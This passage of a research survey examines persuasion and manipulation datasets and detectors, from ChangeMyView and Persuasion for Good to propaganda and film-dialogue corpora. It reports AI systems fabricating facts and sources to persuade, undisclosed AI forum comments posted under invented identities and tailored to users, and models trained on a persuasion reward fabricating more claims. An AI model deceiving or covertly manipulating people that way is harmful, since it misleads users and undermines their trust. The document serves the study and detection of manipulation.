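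The scores for manipulative wording are the language model's ratings of how persuasive a reply is with respect to that strategy, not labels for manipulation. Under the averaging method, a high score makes the reply more likely to be picked as the winner. No person labelled the forum replies for these strategies. The researchers compared their method with human labels on 536 news articles, where it reached an F1 of 0.72, but news articles are very different from replies to a stranger's opinion.

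Even a detector with perfect scores would miss a lot, because the category covers a message's language, not whether the message is true. The table shows the labels an annotator would probably give the five messages used earlier to compare definitions. The last column applies El-Sayed and colleagues' definition.

| Message | Appeal | Personal attack | Strategy | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
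| Rabies warning (true and frightening) | Pathos, logos | No | Call, justification | No |
| Vaccine message (correct appeal to experts) | Ethos | No | Justification | No |
| Battery message (invented trial) | Logos | No | Justification | Yes |
| Fund message (one-sided facts) | Logos | No | Justification | Yes |
| Petition message ("everyone has signed") | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes |

If the battery trial had really taken place, the message would get the same labels in the first three columns but would not be manipulative. The existing labels, even combined, cannot distinguish the two cases, so someone has to reread the comments with that distinction in mind, as Kong and colleagues later did with ChangeMyView comments for SafePersuasion.

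### Ratings before and after reading

A delta records only whether one person who chose to post changed their view. Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness* (2024) describes a more controlled measurement that includes text written by language models. The researchers chose 28 topics on which people were unlikely to have firm views, such as the rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim on each side, making 56 claims. People and several versions of the company's Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words for each claim. The study's 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated their support again. The change in the rating is the argument's persuasiveness score.

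Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, was about as persuasive as non-expert human writers. That comparison is now out of date. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that recent models were more persuasive than standard political campaign advertisements.

The older study is still useful for detection because the researchers used four different prompts. They asked for logical reasoning in one, a compelling case in another, and an expert's mix of rhetorical appeals in a third. The fourth, called "Deceptive", allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and sources, and it produced the most persuasive arguments overall. A detector trained to recognise high-scoring arguments would therefore learn to recognise successful fabrication as well as good arguments.

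*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of experiments on people, describes a study by Timm and colleagues in which AI agents were told to invent plausible statistics. In personalised debates, these agents changed people's positions significantly more often than ordinary human arguments did.

The "Deceptive" and "Logical Reasoning" prompts would be a reasonable way to find candidate examples of manipulation and rational persuasion for annotation, but they record only what the model was allowed to do. A model that is free to invent sources may still write an honest argument, and one asked for logical reasoning may get a statistic wrong. A developer would have to check the claims in each argument before trusting the prompt as a label.

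The ratings are also noisy. Three people rated each argument, and *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic* points out that these were nearly always different people from one argument to the next, who may use the scale differently or find different things convincing. Most participants either didn't change their rating or raised it by one point. The released data contains 3,939 individual ratings but only about 1,313 arguments. Developers who split the data into training and test sets should keep all three ratings of an argument in the same set, or a program could be tested on arguments it was trained on.

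Anthropic also had models do the rating, but their scores did not correlate well with people's. This may be because models favour arguments they wrote themselves or agree too readily with whatever they read.

### Persuasive language without a measured effect

*Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) measures how persuasive a text sounds, not whether it persuaded anyone. Its dataset, PersuasivePairs, contains 2,697 pairs of short texts. One text in each pair comes from an existing source, such as news articles, clickbait headlines, election debates or the ChangeMyView data from *Winning Arguments*. The other is a rewrite by GPT-4, LLaMA 3 or Mixtral, which the researchers asked to use more persuasive language in half of the pairs and less in the other half.

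Three annotators with degrees in the arts or humanities judged each pair. They had to choose the text with more persuasive language, with no option for a tie, and say whether it had marginally, moderately or heavily more. The researchers converted the answers into numbers from −3 to 3, excluding zero, and averaged them. If one annotator finds heavily more persuasive language in the rewrite, another finds moderately more, and the third finds marginally more in the original, the pair scores (3 + 2 − 1)/3, or about 1.3. A score near zero may mean that the texts are similar or that the annotators disagreed.

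Annotators agreed reasonably well overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61. But when the models had tried to make ChangeMyView text more persuasive, the annotators' majority choice showed no agreement with the instruction. The researchers suspect that the forum's jargon made the task harder for both the models and the annotators.

Pauli and colleagues then trained a program to predict the scores. Using it, they found that changing the persona in LLaMA 3's instructions changed how persuasive its paraphrases sounded, even when nobody had asked for persuasion. A developer could use such a program to notice that a chatbot sounds pushier after an update.

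The persuasiveness score could not show the developer whether the chatbot had become manipulative. The researchers define persuasive language as a style that aims to influence the reader, and they note that it can be sound or unsound. A rewrite could make the chatbot's recommendation of a backup drive more persuasive with a vivid and accurate description of how drives fail, or with a false claim that the price goes up tonight. Annotators following the instructions could give both rewrites the same score.

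### Undisclosed AI comments on the forum

People often use ChangeMyView data to study how humans persuade each other, but they can no longer assume that a person wrote each recent comment. On 26 April 2025, the forum's moderators announced that University of Zurich researchers had been secretly posting AI-generated comments to see whether they could change users' minds. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that the project ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts, and that people reviewed the comments before posting.

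The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers measured success in deltas, as Tan and colleagues had. But 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that some of the accounts had made-up identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A second AI system guessed details such as age, race, gender, location and politics from users' posting histories, so that the replies could be tailored to them.

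Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation". The researchers had told them about it only after running it. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

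The experiment is a real case of the invented-brother problem. A user who awarded a delta to the supposed trauma counsellor may have been trusting professional experience that didn't exist. An annotator who saw only the comment might label it ethos or logos and find nothing wrong with it. The tailoring would be even harder to spot, because the evidence is in the user's posting history and the instructions to the model.

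AI-written comments do not affect the original *Winning Arguments* data, which ends in 2015, years before chatbots could write convincing forum comments. Anyone collecting newer threads should record the date of each comment and avoid describing text from the past few years as human-written without evidence. Removing the Zurich accounts would help, but it would exclude only the comments from an experiment that its researchers disclosed. Other people may have posted AI-written comments without telling anyone, and the deltas those comments earned would look like any others.

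## What the Persuasion for Good dialogues and other strategy datasets label

*Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) studies conversations in which one stranger asks another to donate to charity. The listener hasn't asked to be persuaded, unlike people who post on ChangeMyView, who invite others to argue with them. The paper also labels the persuader's sentences by strategy, a method that several later datasets follow. The labels identify moves such as telling a personal story or citing a charity's record, but not whether the story or record is true.

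### Asking a stranger to donate

The researchers recruited 1,285 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and collected 1,017 typed dialogues. In each one, a randomly chosen participant tried to persuade another to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. Persuaders received tips on persuasion strategies, with example sentences. Their partners (the persuadees) knew only that they would be talking about a charity. Afterwards, both people privately entered how much they wanted to give, up to their whole payment. About 54% of persuadees and 42% of persuaders donated something.

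Four research assistants developed a labelling scheme and practised it on shared dialogues until Krippendorff's alpha exceeded 0.70 for every category. They then labelled the rest separately, for a total of 300 dialogues. The table lists the ten strategies, with a judgement on whether a reader can tell from the label alone if a sentence is rational persuasion or manipulation.

| Strategy | What the persuader does | Sentences | Rational or manipulative? |
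|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's credentials and achievements | 779 | Undecidable: they may be invented |
| Donation information | Explains how to donate and how much | 362 | Rational, if accurate |
| Logical appeal | Uses reasoning and evidence | 325 | Undecidable: the evidence may be false |
| Emotional appeal | Tells a moving story, or arouses empathy, anger or guilt | 237 | Undecidable: the feeling may not fit the facts |
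| Task-related inquiry | Asks what the listener thinks of the charity or the task | 180 | Compatible with rational persuasion |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the listener knows the charity | 167 | Compatible with rational persuasion |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the listener's own life and giving | 151 | Undecidable: the persuader may be looking for a weak point |
| Self-modelling | Promises to donate, as an example to follow | 150 | Undecidable: the promise may be false |
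| Foot-in-the-door | Makes a small request, then a larger one | 134 | Undecidable: the persuader may hide the larger request |
| Personal story | Describes someone's experience of giving or being helped | 91 | Undecidable: the story may be invented |

Another 1,737 sentences, such as greetings and direct requests for a donation, count as using no strategy.

None of the ten labels marks a sentence as manipulative. The seven undecidable labels cover 1,867 of the 2,576 strategy sentences, or 72%, so an annotator separating manipulation from rational persuasion would have to reread most of the data. Even a sentence labeled "logical appeal" may give no reason to donate. One of the paper's examples is "You should feel proud of the decision you have made today", which is only praise.

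Self-modelling is the easiest of the seven strategies to check. The researchers recorded persuaders' donations, so someone could compare a promise like "I will match your donation" with the amount the persuader entered a few minutes later.

Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the labels. It was right 74.8% of the time, with a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each category) of 0.596. It often misclassified personal stories as emotional appeals, and foot-in-the-door as logical appeals.

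### Which strategies went with donations

Across 252 persuadees, donation information was the only strategy significantly associated with giving. It may not have caused the donations, since people who already intended to give were more likely to ask how. Older and more agreeable participants were more likely to donate. Emotional appeals made no significant difference overall but were associated with more donations among extroverts. This interested the researchers because they wanted to build a chatbot that would tailor its appeals to the user's personality. They warned against reading too much into results from such a small sample.

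Of the 236 persuadees who agreed in the chat to donate, 88 gave nothing, so the amount donated is a better measure of success than agreement. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* predicts that amount from the persuader's side of the dialogue. But a donation, like a delta, shows that the persuader succeeded but not how.

### One label for honest and manipulative turns

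In a sample dialogue, the persuader mentions that "1,000 children were reportedly killed or injured in intensifying violence" in Syria in early 2018, which annotators labelled an emotional appeal. If the figure is right, the listener's distress fits the facts and is relevant to the decision whether to donate. Another example of the same strategy is "This should make you mad and want to help", which tells the listener what to feel.

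Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, quote a harsher turn from the same dialogues. After saying that children are dying of hunger every minute, the persuader asks, "Don't you want to help stop that?" The question makes a refusal sound like indifference to dying children, although the listener may just need the money. The original scheme gives an attempt to arouse guilt the same label as the report from Syria. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) still combines empathy, guilt and anger in one category.

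Petrova and colleagues had three language models relabel all 10,600 persuader turns using 41 strategies, with guilt induction as its own category. They describe guilt induction as "psychologically manipulative" but group it with appeals to morality and values. The finer labels are an improvement, but the models often assigned different ones (kappas of 0.38 to 0.54). The main model labeled guilt induction in 104 dialogues, and all three models did so in only 16 of those.

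The foot-in-the-door strategy takes at least two requests, but the annotators labelled single sentences. In the sample dialogue, they applied the label to a remark that a "small amount of money can mean a lot", made after the persuader had suggested giving the full 30 cents. The listener already knew about the larger amount, so the remark was hardly deceptive. A persuader who asked for five cents, planning to ask for everything once the listener felt committed, would get the same label.

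An honest personal story and a manipulative one can have identical wording. Wang and colleagues give the example "My brother and I replaced birthday gifts with charity donations". If this happened, the listener has learned about a way of giving that they can copy or ignore, but it is manipulation if the persuader made it up to make the listener feel stingy.

A chatbot that repeated the story would be saying something false, since it has no brother. Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, asked people to rate about 900 two-turn dialogues from nine sources. In some sources commonly used to train chatbots, the raters considered 20–30% of utterances impossible for a machine. A model trained on people's truthful stories can therefore end up making false claims about itself.

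### Whether a good cause is enough

Nobody labelled whether the means of persuasion were manipulative, probably because the goal was charitable. Wang and colleagues write that a persuasive system should start from an "ethical and good intention that benefits the persuadees", and say they chose the donation task because it benefits children. But the persuadees are the people asked to give money, not the children. Wang and colleagues also call for telling users that they are talking to a machine and for monitoring its replies to keep them appropriate and free of discrimination. They don't discuss invented stories or misplaced guilt.

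*Refine and Imitate* (2020), which describes a chatbot that collected $98.76 for Save the Children, likewise puts ethical intention first. Its researchers acknowledge that one of the chatbot's sample statements was inaccurate. They told users at the end of each conversation that it had been with a chatbot.

Whether manipulation is present is a separate question from whether it is justified. The charity's good reputation, the tiny sums and the meal a child receives could help justify making a donor feel guilty, but they don't show that the donor wasn't manipulated. People also use the labels outside the charity setting. A classifier trained on these dialogues will also find "emotional appeal" and "credibility appeal" in a fraudster's messages.

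*Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?* (Guerini, Pianesi and Stock, 2014) reports a test of whether people judge the means of persuasion separately from the cause when the cause is good. The participants were 124 psychology students in Italy, who read versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which sacrificing one person saves many others. In each version, a stationmaster or a computer urges a bystander to act, and the students said whether the words were morally acceptable.

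The students judged a plain argument acceptable in 57% of responses. This fell to 37% when the persuader added that the bystander would become a hero, and to 24% when the persuader added that the bystander would feel guilty for life if they refused. The goal was the same each time, so the students didn't think a good cause justified every means equally. Their judgments didn't differ significantly between human and machine persuaders.

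However, in 55% of responses, people accepted a lie, such as telling the bystander that the victim would survive the fall. Lives were at stake in this experiment, so people may be less forgiving of a lie told to raise 30 cents.

Manipulation may not increase donations. Petrova and colleagues found that 32.7% of dialogues with guilt induction ended in a donation, compared with 56.0% of the others. Persuaders may have turned to guilt because the listener was already resisting, and the timing supports this. When the first guilt-inducing turn came early, 45.9% of dialogues ended in a donation, compared with 15.6% when it came late. The results give charities little reason to rely on guilt, though they do not prove that it puts donors off.

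### Resistance, films and advertisements

Dutt, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *RESPER*, labelled how people resist persuasion. In 530 of the donation dialogues and 800 dialogues in which people bargained over second-hand goods, they marked seven strategies: attacking the source, counter-arguing, citing a personal preference, asking for information, self-pity, hesitating and flatly refusing. The researchers did the labelling themselves, after reaching a kappa of about 0.79 on practice conversations. Their classifier had a macro F1 of 0.558 on the donation dialogues and 0.662 on the bargaining dialogues.

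In the donation dialogues, "What percentage of the money goes to the children?" counts as resistance, although a rational persuader should welcome such a question because the answer lets the listener judge the request. The dataset has no label for whether the persuader answered truthfully. A developer who used it to train a chatbot to overcome resistance could teach the chatbot to treat fair questions as obstacles.

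*INSPIRED* (2020) contains 1,001 conversations, written by pairs of crowd workers, in which one recommended a film to the other. Two experts with linguistic training tested a scheme of eight "sociable" strategies and two kinds of question on 30 of the dialogues, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.77. Crowd workers then labelled the rest, and the experts settled cases where more than one worker disagreed.

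A recommendation counted as successful if the listener watched more than half of the trailer and gave it four or five stars. Similarity was the strategy most strongly associated with success. The researchers' example of it is "Oh, I love Disney as well." A recommender who hates Disney could write the same sentence to win the listener's trust, and it would get the same label. The researchers did not label whether the recommender was sincere or whether the film suited the listener.

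A chatbot trained on the strategy labels wrote five candidate replies at a time and picked one that used encouragement or was the longest. Participants found it more persuasive than a version trained without the labels. *HARPO* (2026) uses a coarser scheme for the same dialogues, in which a language model assigns each utterance to one of 13 classes. One class, "persuade", covers all persuasion strategies.

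*Persuasion Strategies in Advertisements* (Kumar, Jha and colleagues, 2022) labels persuasion strategies in pictures. Marketers made the advertisements, and four research assistants labelled 3,000 of them with up to three of 20 strategies each. The average kappa was 0.55. The researchers divided this by 0.76, the highest value possible given how unevenly the labels were distributed, to get 0.72. That figure isn't comparable with the unadjusted kappas reported for other datasets.

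Some definitions in this scheme describe psychological effects that come close to manipulation. Under scarcity, for example, people may value a product more because they use its availability as a mental shortcut for quality. But the claim "only 20 left" gets the scarcity label whether or not it is true. The "concreteness" label covers facts and statistics used to appeal to logic, and nobody checked whether they were correct. The researchers also left the advertisements' effect on buyers for later work.

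### DailyPersuasion

*Persuading across Diverse Domains* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 instead of human writers. Its DailyPersuasion dataset has 76,000 dialogues based on 13,000 scenarios, from fundraising to persuading a roommate to cook. GPT-4 wrote each scenario, listed about 50 strategies for it and then wrote the conversations, naming the strategy behind each of the persuader's turns. The text is closer to a chatbot's output than the Persuasion for Good dialogues are, but GPT-4 both wrote and labelled it.

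GPT-4 worked from a guideline that recommends strong evidence and clear logic alongside scarcity, authority and gifts that make people feel they should give something back. The guideline does not separate honest uses of these principles from manipulative ones. Annotators read 100 dialogues to check that they were natural and followed the scenario, and 96% passed. ChatGPT compared 600 replies with their strategy labels and found 99.1% consistent, but a natural, correctly labelled reply can still be manipulative.

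Fictional scenarios also make some replies impossible to classify. In one example, a persuader who wants Mike to buy a home security system tells him that "there have been instances of break-ins and theft" nearby. A fact-checker could look up the crime figures for a real neighbourhood, but Mike's doesn't exist, so unless the scenario mentions burglaries, nobody can tell whether the persuader is warning him or making something up to frighten him.

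Jin and colleagues address misuse by filtering the keywords used to create scenarios and requiring users to sign a licence. They also plan a human review before release to remove inappropriate or risky material. The keyword filter, like the choice of a charity in Persuasion for Good, mainly controls what the persuasion is for. The review could catch manipulative replies, but only if the reviewers had a definition of manipulation to apply.

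### Training a model on unsorted strategies

A model trained to imitate these dialogues learns honest and manipulative uses of a strategy together. Jin and colleagues first trained their model, PersuGPT, on DailyPersuasion. In a second stage, PersuGPT wrote two possible replies, and another model played the listener for the next few turns. GPT-4 chose the better conversation, and the researchers trained PersuGPT to prefer the reply that led to it. GPT-4's criteria included factual correctness, persuasiveness and emotional factors, but no separate penalty for pressure or exploiting a weakness.

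Rewarding persuasion alone is riskier. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had small language models play prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each model received a fixed list of evidence and tried to convince another model, playing a juror, that the defendant was guilty. The only substantial reward was for how far the juror's belief moved. Against a hard-to-persuade juror, the models fabricated about one claim per game at the start of training and more than six after 100 steps.

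The juror was a language model, and people might be harder to fool, but research with human participants raises similar concerns. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that extra training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), flattery was associated with 55% higher odds of successful persuasion, and misleading statements with 51% higher odds. Labellers agreed less on misleading statements than on any other category (kappa 0.36), so a developer can't count on catching them afterwards.

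The best results in the trial experiments came from giving the model guidance on acceptable strategies and penalising the others, which requires classifying the strategies first. Wei and colleagues classified 31 strategies as aligned (acceptable) and 11 as misaligned, including false information and threats. Others would classify some strategies differently. For example, anchoring, which uses an initial figure to influence later judgements, is acceptable on this list, but El-Sayed and colleagues associate it with an intermediate risk of process harm.

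Labeling persuasion strategies doesn't reveal lies unless someone also checks the claims. Wei and colleagues could identify fabrications because each trial came with its own evidence. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) applies part of this approach to the Save the Children task by giving a model a few facts about the charity and instructing it to "Never invent facts, numbers, ratings, or sources". A developer could check the model's credibility appeals against those facts. The charity's public records might settle many of the credibility appeals in the 2019 human dialogues, but probably nobody can now verify the persuader's claim that they and their brother gave up birthday presents.

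## What propaganda and mental-manipulation datasets label

Researchers who study propaganda and psychological abuse have labelled harmful influence directly, unlike the people who annotated the charity dialogues. Their datasets contain thousands of examples of text that a manipulation detector should catch, but hardly any chosen as examples of honest persuasion.

### Marking propaganda in news articles

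Early propaganda detectors learned from news articles that were each given their publisher's label. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) objected that propagandistic outlets also publish objective articles to gain credibility, and that respected outlets sometimes push an agenda. They asked annotators to mark the exact words that use a propaganda technique (a span) and to name the technique.

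Annotators who label techniques also don't have to judge intent, which is part of the usual definition of propaganda. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019), which describes a competition on the same kind of data, says that one reason to look for techniques in the language instead is that intent is hard to prove.

The 2019 list has 18 techniques. Some appeal to emotion, such as loaded language, fear-mongering and flag-waving. Others are errors in reasoning, such as the straw man (refuting a distorted version of an opponent's view), the black-and-white fallacy (presenting two options as the only ones) and whataboutism (answering criticism by accusing the critic of hypocrisy).

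Six professional annotators labelled 451 articles, of which 372 came from outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates as propagandistic. The researchers had first tried crowd workers, but found that people seldom recognise propaganda they agree with. Two annotators read each article separately and then settled the final labels with a third person. The work took 395 hours.

The annotators' first readings differed a lot. The researchers measured agreement with gamma, a statistic for tasks in which annotators choose both where a span is and how to label it. The two pairs of annotators scored 0.30 and 0.34 on location alone, and 0.24 and 0.28 when the technique also had to match. Of the 11,122 spans that only one annotator had marked, 53% were kept after the discussion, which means the other annotator had missed them. Both annotators presumably missed some spans as well, and those sentences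 now count as free of propaganda.

A detector that marks slightly too much or too little text should get some credit, so the researchers score overlap in characters. If $S$ is the set of spans the detector marks and $T$ the set the annotators marked, then

$$P = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S,\, t \in T}\frac{|s \cap t|}{|s|} \qquad R = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{s \in S,\, t \in T}\frac{|s \cap t|}{|t|}$$

counting only pairs with the same technique. Suppose the annotators marked "stupid and petty" (16 characters) as loaded language and the detector marked only "stupid" (6 characters). Precision is 6/6, or 1, recall is 6/16, or 0.375, and F1 is about 0.55.

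The best model in 2019 reached an F1 of 0.23 for finding spans of propaganda and naming the technique used in each. On the easier task of deciding whether a sentence contained any propaganda technique, the best F1 was 0.61. Flagging every sentence would have scored 0.39.

The following year, the researchers ran a competition at SemEval, an annual series in which teams build programs for the same language tasks. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes a corpus of 536 articles with 8,981 marked spans. The researchers merged or dropped the rarest techniques, which left 14. After the organisers corrected a scoring bug, the best F1 was 0.52 for finding spans and 0.64 for naming the technique in a span annotators had already found. Systems did best on loaded language and name calling, which are short and common, and struggled with rare techniques such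 as the straw man.

### Honest text with a technique in it

A propaganda technique is not always manipulation. The 2020 paper illustrates repetition with Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech, and name calling with the World Health Organization's description of the coronavirus emergency as "Public Enemy Number 1". The annotators' instructions illustrate appeal to authority with the argument that evolution is true because Richard Dawkins, an expert, says so. The argument is incomplete, but someone who trusts a biologist about biology isn't being manipulated. Da San Martino and colleagues warn users that "not everything that appears to be propaganda actually is".

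The list also leaves out some of the most effective ways to mislead, because the researchers included only techniques that annotators could recognise without looking anything up. They therefore excluded card stacking, which means presenting only the facts that favour one side. The restriction was sensible for annotators reading hundreds of news articles, but it means an unmarked paragraph may be one-sided or false.

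Both problems appear when the list is applied to the five messages used earlier to compare definitions. An annotator would probably mark the vaccine message as an appeal to authority and might mark the rabies warning as an appeal to fear, although both are honest. The annotator would find nothing to mark in the battery message, which cites a trial that never took place, or in the fund message, which is a clear example of card stacking. The list clearly works only for the petition message, which matches the bandwagon technique.

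### More languages, memes and debates

SemEval-2023 Task 3 extended the list to 23 techniques and applied it to paragraphs of news in several languages. The techniques are grouped under the six headings that *Detecting Winning Arguments* later used to score forum replies. The "justification" heading covers appeals to authority, popularity, values and fear, as well as flag-waving, so it is not a label for rational persuasion, despite its name. A paragraph that supports its claim with sound evidence and uses none of these appeals gets no label.

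*SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021) had already adapted the techniques to memes, with 20 for the text alone and 22 for the text and image together. SemEval's 2024 meme task reused that list. Some techniques appear only in the image, so a program that read only the text would miss them. In one example from 2021, the image appeals to fear while the text exaggerates.

Newer datasets have kept the basic design. *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) labels parliamentary debates and social media posts in Slavic languages with 25 techniques. Teams could train their systems on the earlier SemEval data, according to BSNLP's *Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*. *ProBel* (2026) adds a written explanation to each text's labels. It labels a text propagandistic if annotators marked at least one technique and non-propagandistic otherwise.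 For non-propagandistic texts, the explanation gives reasons why no technique is present, but no label records whether the text argues for anything.

The organisers also changed their term from "propaganda techniques" in the 2020 competition to "persuasion techniques" in later ones, and the 2021 paper uses the new term even for the 2020 competition. The labels still come from a tradition of looking for faulty reasoning and emotional pressure, so a developer who knew only the new term might wrongly assume that they cover all persuasion, including the honest kind.

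### Manipulation in film dialogue

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies manipulation between individuals, using a dataset of 4,000 two-character conversations from film scripts. It defines mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Under this definition, a nurse who tricks a patient into taking medicine for the patient's own good is not manipulating the patient.

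The labels have three layers:

- Presence records whether the conversation contains manipulation.
- Technique covers 11 methods: denial, evasion, feigned innocence, rationalisation, playing the victim, playing the servant (passing off a selfish motive as service to a noble cause), shaming, intimidation, brandishing anger, accusation, and persuasion or seduction.
- Targeted vulnerability records what the manipulator exploits in the victim: naivety, dependency, low self-esteem, a tendency to take too much blame, or a tendency to find justifications for hurtful behaviour.

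Of the 2,818 conversations that most annotators called manipulative, 2,154 have a technique label and only 731 have a vulnerability label, because a conversation received a label only if at least two of the three annotators chose it. A developer would therefore have few examples for detecting the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as naivety or low self-esteem.

Manipulation is rare in ordinary film dialogue, so the researchers filtered more than 220,000 exchanges before annotation. They collected 175 phrases, such as "you are too sensitive" and "know your place", from websites about manipulative people, and kept 1,406 conversations that contained close matches. They also asked GPT-4 Turbo to flag manipulative conversations. They read 1,378 of those it flagged and agreed that only 464 were manipulative. They then trained a smaller classifier on the corrected labels, and it picked another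 3,739 of the flagged conversations. Removing duplicates and poor-quality text left 4,876 conversations for annotation.

The non-manipulative conversations in MentalManip are therefore ones that either a phrase list or a pair of language models flagged as suspicious. This makes them harder to classify than random small talk, which is an advantage. But nobody selected them as examples of one character giving another good reasons to do something.

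Seventeen college students labelled the conversations, with three reading each one. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators, was 0.596 on whether manipulation was present. All three agreed on 2,915 conversations. Some annotators reported that after long sessions they began to see manipulation everywhere. Others found conversations in which the characters manipulated each other, which made it hard to say who the victim was.

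The technique "persuasion or seduction" makes it particularly hard to separate manipulation from rational persuasion, because Wang and colleagues define it as using charm, emotional appeal or logical reasoning to lower people's defences. A woman who calmly explained to her suspicious brother why a contract was safe would be using logical reasoning to lower his defences. An annotator would decide whether this was manipulation based on their view of her motives, and the scheme has no label for a character who simply makes a good case.

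### Hostile language mistaken for manipulation

While testing ChatGPT and GPT-4, the researchers noticed that the models often labeled a conversation manipulative because it was generally toxic, for example because a character swore. They then gave three models the 899 conversations that all three annotators had judged non-manipulative. GPT-4 Turbo labeled 312 of them manipulative (35%), Llama-2-13B labeled 879, and Llama-2-7B labeled 895.

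The Llama figures are weak evidence that models confuse manipulation with toxicity, because a model that labels nearly every conversation manipulative isn't reacting to swearing in particular. The GPT-4 Turbo figure is more informative, but the researchers did not report how many of the 312 conversations were toxic. They also toned down some of the profanity to spare the annotators, so the original scripts might have produced more false alarms.

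The researchers trained Llama-2-13B and RoBERTa, a small model often used for classification, on seven existing datasets about toxic speech and mental health. None of the datasets notably improved Llama-2-13B's results over prompting alone. After training on hateful comments from Fox News, RoBERTa didn't flag a single manipulative conversation. Hate speech and manipulation overlap in cases such as intimidation, but people can also manipulate someone while speaking sweetly.

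When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to name the technique, it found 86% of the cases of intimidation but only 40% of persuasion or seduction. Not all hostile techniques were easy to find, though, and the model missed about three-quarters of the cases of brandishing anger. Chatbots are usually polite, so a detector that relied on threats and insults could overlook a chatbot that flattered a lonely user into buying a subscription.

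The overall scores also need to be compared with a baseline. In the test set with unanimous labels, 399 of 583 conversations are manipulative, so a program that always answered yes would be right 68% of the time, with an F1 of 0.81. GPT-4 Turbo, given no examples, was right 66% of the time. Llama-2-13B reached 77% accuracy and an F1 of 0.83 after training on MentalManip. These models are now very old, and researchers have since tried more elaborate prompts on the same data, but the same baseline applies to any later result on this test set.

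### Reality shows, courtrooms and web videos

Three later datasets, MultiManip, LegalCon and ReaMent, replace film scripts with speech closer to real life.

| Dataset | Source | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| MentalManip | Film scripts | 4,000 |
| MultiManip | Reality shows | 220 |
| LegalCon | Courtrooms | 1,063 |
| ReaMent | Web videos | 5,000 |

MultiManip includes conversations among more than two people, where one person may manipulate another through a third. The conversations come from reality shows, which are edited for drama and whose participants know they are on camera. Only about half of the 220 conversations are manipulative. If a detector caught 80% of those, the margin of error would be roughly seven percentage points either way, so the dataset is too small to show which of two similarly good detectors is better.

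LegalCon is the most interesting of the three for rational persuasion, because lawyers are supposed to argue from evidence. Its annotators recorded whether a conversation was manipulative, who the main manipulator was and which techniques were used. All non-manipulative conversations get the same label, though some probably contain excellent arguments and others may consist of a clerk reading out dates.

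ReaMent is the largest of the four datasets, and its real speech from web videos should be less polished than screenplay dialogue. But all four contain only conversations between people, with no examples of a chatbot advising a user. Their non-manipulative conversations still have only the absence of manipulation in common.

### The class that nobody defined

If a dataset doesn't define its negative class, a detector's scores can hide its failure to separate manipulation from honest argument. Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts, of which 100 are manipulative, 50 are rational persuasion and 850 are small talk or neutral reporting. A program that recognises persuasion but can't tell one kind from the other flags all 150 persuasive texts. Its recall is perfect, its precision is 0.67, its F1 is 0.80 and its accuracy is 95%, even though it has wrongly flagged every honest argument in the set. If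 those arguments have no label of their own, the developer will see only 50 false alarms among 900 harmless texts.

In the news data, a detector can take a different shortcut and do fairly well by separating hostile wording from neutral wording, because loaded language and name calling account for just over half of the 7,485 technique instances in the 2019 corpus. The unmarked sentences are also an odd sample of harmless text. Based on average article length, about 87% of all the sentences come from outlets rated as propagandistic, so many of the unmarked sentences come from the same articles as the marked ones.

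This shortcut would work less well on MentalManip. Wang and colleagues ran an emotion classifier over the conversations and found similar distributions of emotions in the manipulative and non-manipulative ones, with joy and anger the most common in both. A program that looked only for anger would flag many conversations that aren't manipulative.

Research on AI-written text uses the same framing. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) took human texts labelled as persuasive from news articles, diplomats' social media posts and ChangeMyView, and had four language models rewrite them in various ways. This produced about 65,000 texts in six languages. They then asked language models to tell persuasive texts from non-persuasive ones. In English, F1 was on average 9.75% higher than for human writing when the models generating the text wrote freely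 from a one-sentence summary, but 20.42% lower when they were told to make the persuasion subtler and harder to detect.

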